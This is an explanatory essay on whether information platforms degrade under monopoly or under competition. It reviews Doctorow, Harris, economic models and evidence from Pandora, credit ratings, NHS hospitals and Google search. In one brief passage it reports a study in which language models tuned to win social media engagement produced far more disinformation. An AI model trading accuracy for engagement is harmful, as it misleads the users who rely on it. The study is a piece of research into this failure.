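# Do Information Platforms Get Worse Under Competition? The Historical Evidence

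## What do the two accounts of platform decline claim?

An information platform is a service that people use to find, read or exchange information, such as a search engine, newspaper, encyclopedia, forum, social network or, most recently, an AI assistant like ChatGPT. Many of these services are free to use and earn their money from advertisers, so when they get worse, users usually notice more ads or poorer results instead of a higher price. Complaints about this are common, and there are two competing popular explanations. The first is that platforms face too little competition. The writer and activist Cory Doctorow named this explanation "enshittification" in 2022, and the American Dialect Society chose the term as its word of the year for 2023. The second explanation is that platforms face too much competition. Each rival cuts some aspect of quality because a firm that does not cut loses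 out, and users end up worse off. Economists and journalists call this a race to the bottom.

### Enshittification

Doctorow's first example was the search engine of Amazon, an online shop. *How monopoly enshittified Amazon*, a November 2022 post on his blog, Pluralistic, drew on a Washington Post investigation of what customers see when they search for cat beds. Ads filled the whole first screen, including one for a dog carrier that Amazon itself makes. Ads and promotions of Amazon's own products took up more than half of the first five screens. Amazon showed twice as many ads as Target, a rival American retailer, and four times as many as Walmart. Doctorow traced this to Prime, Amazon's prepaid delivery subscription. By his figures, more than 90 percent of Prime members begin their searches on Amazon, so sellers have to sell there, and Amazon can make them bid against one another for the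 top of the page.

Two months later he turned the example into a general sequence. In Pluralistic's *Tiktok's enshittification*, he wrote that a platform is first good to its users, often at a loss that investors cover. Once those users depend on it, the company worsens the service for them to benefit its business customers, meaning advertisers, sellers and publishers. Once the business customers depend on it too, the company takes the value back from them for its owners, and finally the platform dies. According to Doctorow, Amazon sold goods below cost and kept its search results clean, then courted sellers with low commissions, then raised its fees until they took 45 percent or more of the sale price. Amazon disputes this. In NPR's *A theory why the internet is going down the toilet* (2025), its spokesperson said that selling fees are 15 percent or less in most categories and that Doctorow's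 figure includes optional services such as logistics and advertising.

Doctorow (2023), in *Social Quitting*, used two ideas from economics to explain why users put up with the second stage. A service has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. People join Facebook because their friends are there, and then give others a reason to join. A switching cost is what a user loses in time, data, contacts or habits by moving to a rival. Someone who quits Facebook, for example, loses easy contact with everyone who stays. The higher the switching cost, the worse a company can treat users before they leave. Multi-homing, which means using several rival services at once, makes leaving easier. Facebook relied on multi-homing when it was the challenger. It offered MySpace users a tool that brought their MySpace messages into Facebook and sent their replies back,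 so they could join Facebook without giving up MySpace.

Doctorow's explanation for platform decline has shifted. In January 2023 he called decline "seemingly inevitable" for any company that stands between two groups of customers and can easily change who gets what. In *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story* (2024), he tried to explain why the same people running the same companies had begun to behave so much worse. He argued that they had always tried to squeeze their users, but that four constraints used to stop them. Competition faded as antitrust authorities let companies merge with their rivals. Regulation faded with it, because a handful of firms can agree on a lobbying strategy. Doctorow added in *Why Does Everything Online Suck Now?* that a hundred firms cannot easily do so. Users lost "self-help", the freedom to repair a service for themselves with tools such as ad blockers,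 as companies used intellectual property law against it. Engineers who could once refuse to build bad features lost their bargaining power in mass layoffs.

*Enshittification* (Doctorow, 2025), the book that grew out of the essays, has chapters on all four. In its introduction, which the bookseller Porchlight published as *An Excerpt from Enshittification*, Doctorow blames "specific policy decisions, made by named individuals", which other people could reverse. He attributes platform decline to weak competition, weak regulation and the barriers that keep users from leaving, not to competition itself.

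The ending has also changed. In the 2023 essay, platforms die. In the 2024 version, they survive on "the least amount of value that can keep everyone locked into the platform", and in the book, as quoted in Prospect's *Cory Doctorow* (2025), they become "a giant pile of shit". *Social Quitting* announced a mass exodus from Facebook, but Pixel Envy's *Cory Doctorow Turned His Word of the Year Into a Whole Book* points out that Meta, Facebook's owner, reported growing numbers of Facebook users in the quarters that followed. The later ending is more plausible but harder to test than the first, since a bad service full of people who cannot leave may have as many users as a good one.

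### The race to the bottom

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, argued the opposite before the US Senate Commerce Committee in June 2019. He said that companies that sell advertising earn more the longer they hold people's attention, which is limited, so when one company finds a stronger hook, its rivals need an even stronger one. In his account, the first hooks were "pull to refresh", which works like a slot machine, and the endless feed, which removes the natural moments to stop. Follower counts and likes then got people hooked on attention from one another. After that, companies competed with algorithms that predict which video or post will keep each person watching longest. Harris called this competition a "race to the bottom of the brain stem" and reminded the senators that Fred Rogers, the children's television host, had brought them a similar worry about television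 fifty years before.

Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who teaches antitrust, had said much the same in an October 2016 interview, Columbia Law School's *Paying (for) Attention*. Wu argued that the competition for eyeballs had intensified in almost every way and that "the race is usually to the bottom", because lurid material wins, at least in the short term. His examples were the news programme Nightline, once respectable and later a tabloid show, and major print outlets that borrowed techniques from BuzzFeed. These are illustrations, and although Harris's written testimony has plenty of figures on harm, none compares a period of fierce rivalry with a calmer one.

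The blogger Scott Alexander gave the argument its most general form, and the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, uses his passage to define the idea. In his version, competitors all want more of one thing, and someone finds a way to get it by sacrificing something else of value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper and the rest die out. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but everyone is worse off.

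Customers who dislike the sacrifice can switch to a competitor that has not made it, but only if they know about it. In Alexander's coffee example, which the blog post *Moloch* repeats, plantations discover a pesticide that raises their yield but makes coffee drinkers ill. The drinkers don't know about the pesticide, and the government has not yet regulated it. A grower who refuses to use it has a smaller crop and gets no extra sales or higher price in return.

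A race to the bottom is most plausible where the quality at stake is hidden, meaning that users cannot judge it or learn about it only much later. Accuracy, independence and privacy are often hidden in this way: few readers can tell that an encyclopedia has the wrong date for a treaty. Visible quality, such as speed, clutter or ease of use, is what users can assess while using a service, and rivals may well be improving it at the same time. Harris's case is a little different, because people can see the endless feed but discover late, if at all, how it has harmed them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a trade-off between engagement and accuracy in simulations. Language models that they tuned to win social media audiences gained 7.5 percent in engagement and produced 188.6 percent more disinformation.

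Even then, the race depends on the strong assumption that a firm that doesn't cut will not survive. A newspaper with loyal subscribers, or a website that doesn't need to make a profit, may have enough slack to survive without cutting.

### What a new rival should do

Suppose a new search engine attracts some of an established one's users. If Doctorow is right, the established engine has to treat people better because they can now leave, and the effect should grow as switching gets easier. If Harris is right, the established engine lowers quality further to win back the lost attention. Asking whether platforms degrade under competition therefore means asking both whether quality falls when rivalry weakens and whether it falls when rivalry intensifies. Both answers could be yes if quality is highest at a moderate level of rivalry. The new search engine could also push visible quality up and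 hidden quality down, in which case a study that looked at only one would miss the change in the other.

Doctorow and Harris also mean different things by competition. Harris describes Facebook as being in an arms race with YouTube and others, while Doctorow describes it as a company whose users would lose too much by leaving. Both descriptions can be true, because no other network has the same friends on it, but Facebook still competes with every other app on the phone for users' time, and people use several of these apps.

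Paul Belleflamme, an economist at UCLouvain in Belgium, has examined Doctorow's thesis against standard platform economics. In *Are digital platforms bound to decay?* (2025), he accepts that platforms favour different groups at different stages and that dominant ones can abuse their position, but he rejects the idea that dominance makes their decline inevitable and adds that intense rivalry can also cause decay. A shorter version, *"Enshittification", Explained*, gives his reasoning. A platform cannot take back all the value, because its users create much of it and the total shrinks when they leave. But where one side pays nothing, a near-monopolist's power tends to result in lower quality, such as looser checks on sellers, cluttered feeds and rankings that favour paying clients. Most such platforms get worse but stay profitable.

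Belleflamme's example of the other route is China's food-delivery war, in which Meituan, Ele.me and JD.com spent billions on subsidies and discounts. Consumers were delighted at first, but merchants came under pressure, riders' pay fell and the companies' profits shrank. Belleflamme warns that when conditions worsen for one side of a platform, the other sides are soon affected.

The case is less clear than it looks. Zhang and Song write in ProMarket that JD.com entered the market in February 2025 by playing on riders' and merchants' grievances against the incumbents. It pledged to pay social security fees for full-time riders and to waive a year's registration fees for new merchants, so it began by offering better terms to the groups that Belleflamme describes as losing out. Those pledges may have been the kind of first-stage lure that Doctorow describes. Competition through cash discounts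 on meals also differs from competition between free information services.

In *The General Theory of Enshittification*, the economist Paul Krugman analyzes the thesis with a small mathematical model. He considers a firm whose product has network effects and works out its most profitable path over time. The firm first offers a very good deal to build up its customer base, then raises the price in one sudden jump. It survives, squeezing customers just hard enough that the base stops growing, and Krugman interprets Facebook's plateau the same way. He thinks the logic applies to any business with network effects.

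Krugman's model varies only price, not quality, although he treats the two as interchangeable ways of squeezing customers. The firm in the model is also a monopolist, so the model can't show whether a rival's arrival would help or hurt. But it does raise the possibility that a platform may get worse simply because it has matured, with no change in competition.

### What a fair test needs

A test of platform decline needs to measure the quality of the service itself, because user counts include people who are locked in as well as people who prefer the service. When an interviewer for Marketplace's *A theory of how internet platforms die* (2023) remarked that people were still using these supposedly dying services, Doctorow asked whether someone who keeps Prime after the local shops have closed is showing a preference or is locked in. Researchers can instead measure ad load, which is the amount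 of advertising per page, hour or session, and they can check facts or rankings against an independent standard. The NPR article repeats one such figure from Doctorow's book, that the best match for an Amazon search is on average seventeen places down the page. This kind of quality is hidden from shoppers who buy the first item, since they never learn what was further down. To show decline, researchers also need an earlier measurement for comparison.

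It also needs a measure of competition that fits the claim. The number of firms is a poor measure if users can't switch between them, and market share can mislead if most people use several services at once.

Testing the two accounts requires cases where market share and age change separately, either over time or between markets. Krugman's model shows why one platform's history is weak evidence, since its market share and age usually rise together and either could explain the squeeze. It helps to compare platforms of similar age that face different amounts of competition, or to follow one platform before and after a rival arrives alongside a similar market where none did. Bad service can also attract rivals. JD.com entered food delivery partly because riders and merchants were unhappy, so someone who looked only at where rivals entered might blame them for bad service that was already there.

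The choice of cases matters as much as the measurements. *Social Quitting* lists SixDegrees, Friendster, MySpace and Bebo, all of which collapsed, and the case studies in the 2025 book are Facebook, Amazon, the iPhone and Twitter, all of which Doctorow presents as declines. Suppose thirty platforms face weak rivals and ten face strong ones, and half of each group declines. Anyone who studies only the twenty that declined will find that fifteen of them faced weak rivals, even though the strength of the rivals made no difference. Wu's choice of Nightline has the same flaw in the opposite direction. Researchers can avoid this by picking platforms by type or period before looking at how they turned out, and by including the unremarkable ones that stayed good.

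Memory makes the problem worse. People remember a famous collapse but have no reason to write about a forum that has worked tolerably for twenty years. They also remember the past as better than it was. Krugman warns against the fantasy that nice people once ran these businesses for the public good, and Doctorow describes MySpace at its height as "overly complex, filled with spam, and often joyless". Old newspaper issues, archived search pages and ratings from the time are safer evidence of past quality than anyone's recollection.

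## What does economic theory predict rivalry will do to quality?

Economists often treat the ads on a free service as its price. A company that shows more ads earns more from each user but keeps fewer users. A small model of this tradeoff can predict how ad load changes when a rival arrives, and it can be extended to hidden aspects of quality, such as whether anyone checks the facts.

### Advertising under rivalry

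Suppose a platform with no ads has an audience of 1, meaning everyone who might use it, and each ad drives away a fraction s of that full audience. With an ad load of a, the platform keeps an audience of 1 − s·a. If an ad shown to the full audience earns one unit of revenue, the platform earns a(1 − s·a). Revenue rises until a = 1/(2s), then falls because the platform loses more revenue from departures than it gains from extra ads.

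The share of the potential audience that each ad drives away, s, is small when users have nowhere else to go or when switching costs are high. Suppose s is 0.05. The platform does best with 10 ads, which leave it half of its potential audience and earn it 5 units. Then a good alternative opens and s rises to 0.125. Showing 10 ads would now leave the platform with no users, since eight are enough to drive everyone away. Its best choice is 4 ads, which earn it 2 units.

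Users see fewer ads, as Doctorow would expect. The endless feeds and likes in Harris's account work differently, because they keep people on the platform. A rival gives a platform a reason to cut whatever immediately drives users away and to add whatever keeps them, whether or not it is good for them. The model also assumes that ad prices stay the same. If the rival competes for advertisers too, the platform's revenue falls further.

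### Accuracy and the value of a reputation

Now suppose the platform can check its facts at a cost of 1 unit per period, and users cannot see whether it does. In each period that it skips the checks, there is a 0.1 probability that users find out and all leave for good. The discount factor is 0.9, meaning a unit of revenue next period is worth 0.9 units today.

A platform with revenue R that checks its facts earns R − 1 each period, which is worth (R − 1)/(1 − 0.9) in total. A platform that skips the checks earns R each period but has only a 0.9 chance of surviving into the next, so its earnings are worth R/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) in total.

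| Revenue per period | Chance of discovery per period | Value of checking | Value of skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 40 | 26.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10 | 5.4 |

Before the rival arrives, the platform earns 5 units and checking is profitable. Afterwards it earns 2, just below the roughly 2.1 units needed to make checking profitable when users have a 0.1 chance of catching errors. Rivalry has cut both advertising and accuracy, but users notice only the drop in advertising. If users had a 0.3 chance of catching errors, the threshold would be about 1.4 and the platform would keep checking, though a strong enough rival could push revenue below that too.

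The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler made the general argument in 1981. Customers who cannot inspect a product before they buy it can still trust the seller if the seller earns more from years of repeat business than from cheating them once. The price therefore has to be higher than the cost of making a good product, since a company with no profit has nothing to lose when its customers leave. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) summarizes this line of work as showing that quality can survive imperfect information if customers can recognize it afterwards and sellers want them to come back. In the example, the platform's profit is what it stands to lose, and the chance of discovery corresponds to how well customers recognize quality afterwards.

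The example also assumes that discovery ends the business, which is unlikely for a platform whose users are locked in. Suppose the platform earning 5 units would keep 80 percent of its revenue after the scandal. Skipping the checks is then worth about 45 units, compared with 40 for checking, so it skips them. A platform can therefore neglect accuracy either because its users will stay anyway or because fierce rivals have left it little to lose. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites a 2002 paper by the economist Johannes Hörner for the idea that competition may strengthen the incentive to protect a reputation, since losing a good name is a threat only if customers have somewhere else to go. Rivals may also catch one another's errors. If the rival in the example cut the platform's revenue from 5 to 2 but also raised the chance of discovery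 from 0.1 to 0.3, the platform would keep checking.

Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026) derive a similar condition from the audience's side in *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity*. In their model, content makers choose between good content, which takes effort, and poor content, which takes none. Both earn the same amount per view. Viewers have time for only a share σ of all items, and can either watch at random or incur a search cost to pick out the good ones. Picking is worthwhile only if m × σ(1 − σ) × g exceeds the search cost, where m is the number of makers and g is how much more viewers gain from a good item than from a poor one.

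With 20 makers, σ = 0.5 and g = 1, the left side of the condition is 5. If the search cost is 10, viewers stop picking and makers stop trying. Raising the payment per view cannot prevent this collapse, because payment is not part of the condition. If g rises to 3 and the search cost is only 2, good and poor content coexist. Having more makers makes collapse less likely, contrary to a simple race to the bottom. This is partly because viewers in the model watch a fixed share of all items, so they watch more when more are available. Chujyo and colleagues do not test the model on real audiences.

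### When users write the content

On a forum or social network, users write most of what other users read, so the company controls quality only indirectly. *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (Zhang, 2025) models how heavy advertising drives away the users who write the best posts.

In the model, every user joins exactly one of two platforms. A user's benefit from a platform is Q + β·n − a, where Q is the average quality of its posts, n is its share of all users and a is its ad load. The weight β is how much the user cares about the platform's size relative to its quality, and it is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across users. Zhang's main assumption is that people who care more about quality also write better posts, so the average quality of a user's posts falls by λ as β goes from 0 to 1. Users know the ad load and average quality of both platforms. The platforms have no costs,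 and each earns its ad load times its share of users.

Users who care most about size then join the larger platform, and those who care most about quality, who are also the best writers, join the smaller one. The smaller platform's posts are better on average by λ/2. If λ is 0.1 and both platforms show equally many ads, the smaller one has about 6 percent of users. When the larger platform adds advertising, it loses its best remaining writers first. Once its ad load exceeds its rival's by 1/8 − λ/2 (0.075 here), a quarter of all users are on the smaller platform, and any further increase makes everyone else leave too. With λ at 0.2 the limit is only 0.025, so a platform that depends heavily on its best writers has to show fewer ads.

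In this model, each user writes equally well on either platform, so advertising changes where the good posts are but not how many there are. Someone who moves to the smaller platform lowers the average quality of both, because they write better than the average user they leave and worse than the average user they join. The model doesn't allow writers to stop posting or to post on both platforms, as real writers might.

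Zhang concludes that the larger platform ends up with the whole market because the smaller one cannot make a profit even with no ads. But this does not follow from Zhang's formulas. When the larger platform's ad load is at its limit and the smaller one shows no ads, the smaller one still has a quarter of the users. If λ is 0.1, it could raise its ad load to 0.01, keep about 18 percent of users and earn something from them. The sorting of users and the limit on advertising do not depend on this conclusion.

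Zhang applies the argument to Economics Job Market Rumors, an anonymous forum for academic economists, treating its abundant toxic content as if it were advertising. The American Economic Association set up EconSpark as a more professional alternative, but it failed to replace the older forum. On this reading, people stayed because the older forum's size outweighed its unpleasantness. The example illustrates the model but does not test it. To support the link between caring about quality and writing well, Zhang cites hobbyist forums and academic platforms but does not measure the link. Zhang also notes that subscriptions would weaken the result, since paying users would not see the ads.

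### How many listeners do ads drive away?

Pandora, an American internet radio service, ran an experiment that comes close to measuring s. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers almost 35 million listeners over 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora randomly assigned listeners to a control group with the usual ad schedule or to one of nine groups, which combined three, four or six ad breaks per hour with an average of one, one and a half or two ads per break. Advertisers did not fill every slot, so the nine groups heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads per hour, and the control group heard 3.6.

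Each additional ad per hour reduced listening by 2.1 percent, and the relationship was almost exactly linear. Most of the loss came from people who listened on fewer days or had stopped altogether by the final month. Only about a fifth came from shorter listening on the days people used Pandora. Each additional ad per hour raised the share of listeners who paid for the ad-free version by 0.14 percentage points and the share who had stopped listening by 0.34 points.

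In the simple model, Pandora's s was about 0.02, so listeners put up with more advertising than the example's s of 0.05 would suggest. Revenue would peak at about 26 ads per hour, but Pandora played fewer than four. The model's straight line may not hold as far as 26 ads, and Pandora could not sell all the slots it already had, so additional slots would not each have brought in the same revenue. Still, the fear of losing listeners cannot by itself explain why Pandora played so few ads.

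Listeners also reacted slowly. The effect grew for 12 to 15 months before it levelled off, and a test of a month or two would have found about a third of it. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, a study of a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, also found that listening took more than a year to settle. Google has run long experiments on search advertising for similar reasons. If the true s were 0.05 and a company relying on a short test believed it was a third of that, the company would show 30 ads where 10 would be best, and in the model 20 are enough to lose every user. A platform can therefore get worse because of bad measurement, even if competition hasn't changed and the company has no plan to exploit its users.

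The experiment cannot show how much a new rival raises s, because listeners in every group could switch to the same alternatives. But it does show how misleading estimates made without random assignment can be. When Goli and colleagues used only the control group, they estimated losses of 3.5 to 11.5 percent per ad instead of 2.1 percent. One reason was that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an ad, so people who listened for many hours ran out of ads. This made it look as though fewer ads had made them listen longer.

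### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

Hidden quality is hard to measure because researchers usually cannot see it either. Economists have compared newspapers before and after a rival enters, but it is often hard to tell which newspaper was more accurate. Credit ratings are easier to judge. A rating grades how likely a company is to repay its debts, and the company eventually repays or defaults. Investors can read ratings for free while the companies that borrow the money pay for them, much as readers use a free website while advertisers pay. The borrowers want high ratings whether or not they are accurate.

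Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the American market. Fitch, a much smaller agency, merged with another in 1997 and bought two more in 2000. Its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but growth varied by industry. Its average share in real estate rose from 17 percent in the late 1990s to 42 percent in the early 2000s, while in air, water and truck transport it rose only from 12 to 15 percent. Becker and Milbourn used this variation to study how the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave between 1995 and 2006 changed with Fitch's share.

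As Fitch gained share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a rating one step higher for about one company in five, or one in nine with stricter controls. Ratings also became a worse guide to the interest rates that investors demanded. When Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer "investment grade", compared with only 2.2 times when Fitch's share was high. These two figures come from one version of the analysis, but the other tests also found that rating quality was lower where competition was stronger.

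Fitch did not expand into industries at random, so something else may have caused the decline. For example, it might have grown fastest where defaults were hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn checked this by predicting defaults from company accounts, and their predictions were just as accurate where Fitch was strong. Borrowers might also have shopped around for the most generous agency, but Moody's and S&P rate almost every public corporate bond whether or not the borrower pays, so a company could not avoid a bad rating from them by going to Fitch.

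Becker and Milbourn think competition most likely made a reputation for accuracy less valuable. As in the fact-checking example, the agencies expected to earn less from a good name, and inaccurate ratings took a long time to discover, since many bonds are first rated ten or twenty years before they have to be repaid. Competition seems to have helped in other markets they mention. Stock analysts, whose forecasts are soon proved right or wrong, did better work when they had more competitors, and insurance ratings improved when S&P challenged the only established agency. This would fit the idea that quality is best at a moderate level of rivalry, although insurance and corporate bonds are different markets and no study has followed either from one agency to three.

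The opposing view is that agencies would not risk their reputations by inflating ratings. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined Fitch's growth to compare the two views. The effect may also depend on who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which studied ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. DBRS appeared to be lenient to win business, so the established agencies did not simply copy its leniency.

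### Hospitals that competed on price and on quality

Patients in England's National Health Service (NHS) pay nothing for hospital care. In 1991 the government created an "internal market", in which hospitals competed for contracts from the public bodies that bought care for local patients. It promoted this competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it. *Competition and quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) compared areas with more and less competition over these years, measuring quality by deaths among heart-attack patients. The 2003 version of the study based its measure of competition on the hospitals within 30 minutes' drive.

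Where competition was stronger, patients waited less for treatment but more heart-attack patients died. The gap in death rates was widest around 1995, when competition peaked. According to PA Business (2008), the extra deaths more than cancelled out a 7 percent gain from better technology. Contract buyers could easily compare prices and waiting times but had little information about how well hospitals treated patients. Propper and colleagues concluded that hospitals had focused on what buyers could measure and neglected the rest. They also noted that heart attacks are emergencies, so patients have little choice of hospital. Hospitals may have improved other treatments to win business, so overall quality could have risen even as heart-attack care got worse.

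In 2006 the government tried competition again with different rules. Patients could choose their hospital, the government published information on quality, and hospitals received a fixed price for each procedure. Cooper and colleagues found that deaths after heart attacks then fell faster where patients had more hospitals to choose from. In areas one standard deviation higher on their competition index, the death rate fell by an extra 0.31 percentage points per year, from an average of 13.8 percent. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) studied 162 hospitals and also found that competition saved lives after the reform without raising costs.

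Propper argued in Research in Public Policy (2010) that price explained the difference. When hospitals can negotiate prices and buyers cannot easily see quality, hospitals compete by cutting prices, and care suffers. When the price is fixed, they have to attract patients in some other way. A free website has a fixed price of zero, but its ad load also works like a price, and a rival can force it down. In the fact-checking example, the lower ad load takes away the money that made accuracy worthwhile. Patients after 2006 also had family doctors who sent many patients to the same hospitals and could see how they fared. This made poor care easier to discover, and readers of a website usually lack such help.

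Whether the 2006 rules caused the improvement is disputed. Cooper and colleagues found that death rates had been moving in parallel in more and less competitive areas before the reform. *Patient choice and the effects of hospital market structure on mortality*, which covers 2002 to 2011, found instead that hospitals with more rivals started with higher death rates for heart attacks and hip fractures, and that the gap was already shrinking before patients got their new choice. For strokes, the number of rivals made no difference. The higher starting death rates are consistent with lasting harm from the competition of the 1990s, but they do not show that competition was the cause.

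## Did web search get worse, and was rivalry the cause?

Web search has been both a crowded market and a near-monopoly, which makes it a useful test of the two accounts. In the late 1990s many search engines competed for users. Google then held most of the market for about two decades, until AI chatbots began answering the same kinds of question in late 2022. Nobody has measured the quality of search results consistently over that whole period. The evidence consists of early research papers, court records, experiments and a year-long study of spam. It does not show a general collapse in either period, but it does show that Google could have let its results get worse without losing much money.

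### The crowded market

In the late 1990s people could choose between AltaVista, HotBot, Lycos, Excite and several other search engines, but the results were often poor. Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then doctoral students at Stanford, reported in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998) that in November 1997 only one of the four leading commercial engines listed itself in the top ten results for a search on its own name. Brin and Page were promoting their own engine, Google, but anyone could have repeated the test.

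Search engines of the time relied heavily on the words in a page, so site owners could climb the rankings by repeating popular terms. Google's PageRank method also counted the links to a page, giving more weight to links from pages that had many links to them. Several older engines were turning into portals, which offered news, email and shopping to keep visitors on the site. Competing for visitors' time gave portals little reason to improve their search engines, because a good search engine sends people elsewhere.

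Some engines also sold places in their results. Open Text tried this in 1996 and caused an uproar. GoTo.com, which opened in 1998, auctioned places in its results and showed the price beside each listing. It then supplied the listings to larger sites, and many engines put paid results under vague headings such as "Featured Listings".

In 1998, two years before Google started selling ads, Brin and Page expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Their own prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers, and they doubted that an engine that sold ads to phone companies could justify showing it. They worried most about small biases, because an engine could rank friendly companies slightly higher and competitors slightly lower and hardly anyone would be able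 to tell.

In 2001 the consumer group Commercial Alert complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about several search engines, including AltaVista, Lycos and Microsoft's. FTC staff replied in June 2002 that engines should label paid results clearly and conspicuously, but took no action against any company. They cited a survey in which 60 percent of American internet users had not heard that some engines took money for prominent places. So in a market full of rivals, several engines had made their results less independent in a way that was hidden from users, much as the race to the bottom predicts.

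The engine that won, however, labelled its ads and had better results. Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that judges have been too gentle with Google, but he accepts that it captured the market by making a superior tool with a clean interface. Users could see that Google found what they wanted, but it is less clear that they chose it for its labels. Labelling was still a problem after the crowd of rivals had gone. In 2013, when Google had long been dominant, the FTC wrote to search engines again because ads had become harder to tell from other results.

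### What Google did with its dominance

Google handled 80 percent of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90 percent by 2020, when Microsoft's Bing had about 6 percent. These figures come from the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), in which Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. The case was about default search engines, which phones and browsers use unless someone changes the setting. In 2021 Google paid Apple, Samsung and other companies more than $26 billion for default placement, almost four times all its other search costs combined, and its partners agreed not to preload a competing engine.

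Rivalry helped create these deals. Google's first licence to Apple was not exclusive, according to the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026). Google began paying for exclusivity in 2005, after it began to worry that Yahoo would replace it. Neither popular account has much about companies responding to a competitor by paying to keep it away from users.

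In a 2020 test, Google weakened major parts of its ranking system for about three months, lowering quality by one point on its internal scale, which relies on human raters. Removing Wikipedia from the index would have lowered it by only about half a point. The one-point drop reduced search revenue by 0.66 to 0.99 percent. Mehta concluded that Google could make its results significantly worse without a significant loss of revenue. Pandu Nayak, a Google search executive, cautioned that a much larger drop in quality might at some point cause users to leave in large numbers.

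The test was also short, at three months. Pandora's listeners took more than a year to react fully to extra ads, and if searchers are as slow, the eventual loss could be up to three times as large, though still only about 3 percent.

Revenue can rise when search results get worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012), by Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a bug that gave some Bing users very poor results. Queries per person rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per person by more than 30 percent, because people had to search again and clicked on more ads. In a 2019 email that became a trial exhibit, Ben Gomes, then head of Google search, warned colleagues that Google could easily increase queries in ways that would hurt users, such as turning off spelling correction. The journalist Ed Zitron used this and other emails in *The Man Who Killed Google Search* (2024)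 to argue that the advertising side of the company had won and that search had suffered. The emails show pressure from the advertising side, which Gomes objected to, but they do not show that anyone made the results worse. Google says that its ad systems do not affect its unpaid results.

The government tried to prove a decline at trial by pointing to a period when Google's index of web pages shrank, to slower results and to complaints from employees. It also cited a campaign called "Go Big in Europe", which Google launched when regulators there made Android phones offer a choice of search engines. Mehta was not persuaded. He found little sign that Google had shelved new technology or spent less on research than others in the industry, and he noted that search had changed dramatically in 15 years, largely because of Google. He wrote that monopolists also have reasons to innovate, since a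 better product can increase their share and delay the arrival of competitors.

Google may also have felt more competition than its market share suggests. It studied whether young people were turning to social media for answers. Of the 18- to 24-year-olds in its sample, all daily TikTok users, 63 percent said they used TikTok as a search engine. But the US District Court for the District of Columbia also found that Google does not consider whether users will go to any specific competitor when it changes its search product.

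Google did respond to Bing on speed. In 2017 it compared the two engines on certain popular queries and found that Bing's first result arrived sooner 98 percent of the time, by about 300 milliseconds. Google's page took more than three seconds to load a quarter of the time. The company then started Project Folly, which cut the delay. At least in this case, Bing's small share was enough to prompt an improvement in a quality that users notice immediately.

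Google used its power more plainly against advertisers. Mehta found that it had raised the price of text ads, often by 5 to 15 percent at a time, by adjusting the auctions that set them. It also gave advertisers less information and less control over which searches triggered their ads. This resembles the later stage of enshittification, but Doctorow's sequence requires search results to get worse first, and Mehta did not find that they had.

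Harm to users is more likely to show up in privacy, since few of them know what data a search engine keeps. By default, Google retains a user's search history for 18 months. In a survey in the court record, 74 percent of users wanted less than a year and 49 percent wanted a month or less. A Google witness said the company wanted more than a year of data to capture seasonal patterns, and chose 18 months over 13 because 13 "felt like a really weird number". DuckDuckGo, which does not track its users, has had only limited success, but it also lacks Google's default deals, so its small share does not prove that people are indifferent to privacy.

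### Why so few people leave

If Google could get worse without losing its users, they must have had some reason to stay. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, looked for that reason in an experiment with 2,354 desktop internet users, 96 percent of whom did most of their searching on Google. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and the researchers randomly assigned them to groups.

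One group had to choose a default engine and received help in setting it. Only 1.2 percent of its Google users chose Bing. Researchers offered Google users in another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58 percent switched. When those who switched later had to choose without payment, 33 percent kept Bing. Two-thirds of those who kept it said it was better than they had expected. A third group was offered $10 to use Bing for two days and then heard nothing more. Two months later, 46 percent of those who had accepted were still using it. Some preferred it, but 42 percent of those who stayed said they had forgotten to switch back or had been too lazy.

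The extension also made Bing worse for some of the people trying it, by reversing the order of the unpaid results on each page. They rated its results and overall quality lower. But Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, which is not statistically significant, though the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points. For other users the extension removed most of Bing's ads, and the estimated effect of ads on people's choice of search engine was also small and indistinguishable from zero.

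Allcott and colleagues estimate that switching costs, the usual explanation for lock-in, are negligible, but that 34 percent of users persistently pay no attention to the choice of search engine. Google therefore faces little competitive pressure to keep these users, even though switching is easy. Many other users underestimate Bing because they have never used it. The researchers calculate that removing all these obstacles would raise Bing's share of desktop search from 11 to 24 percent. Most people would still choose Google, so its dominance is due partly to quality and partly to habit.

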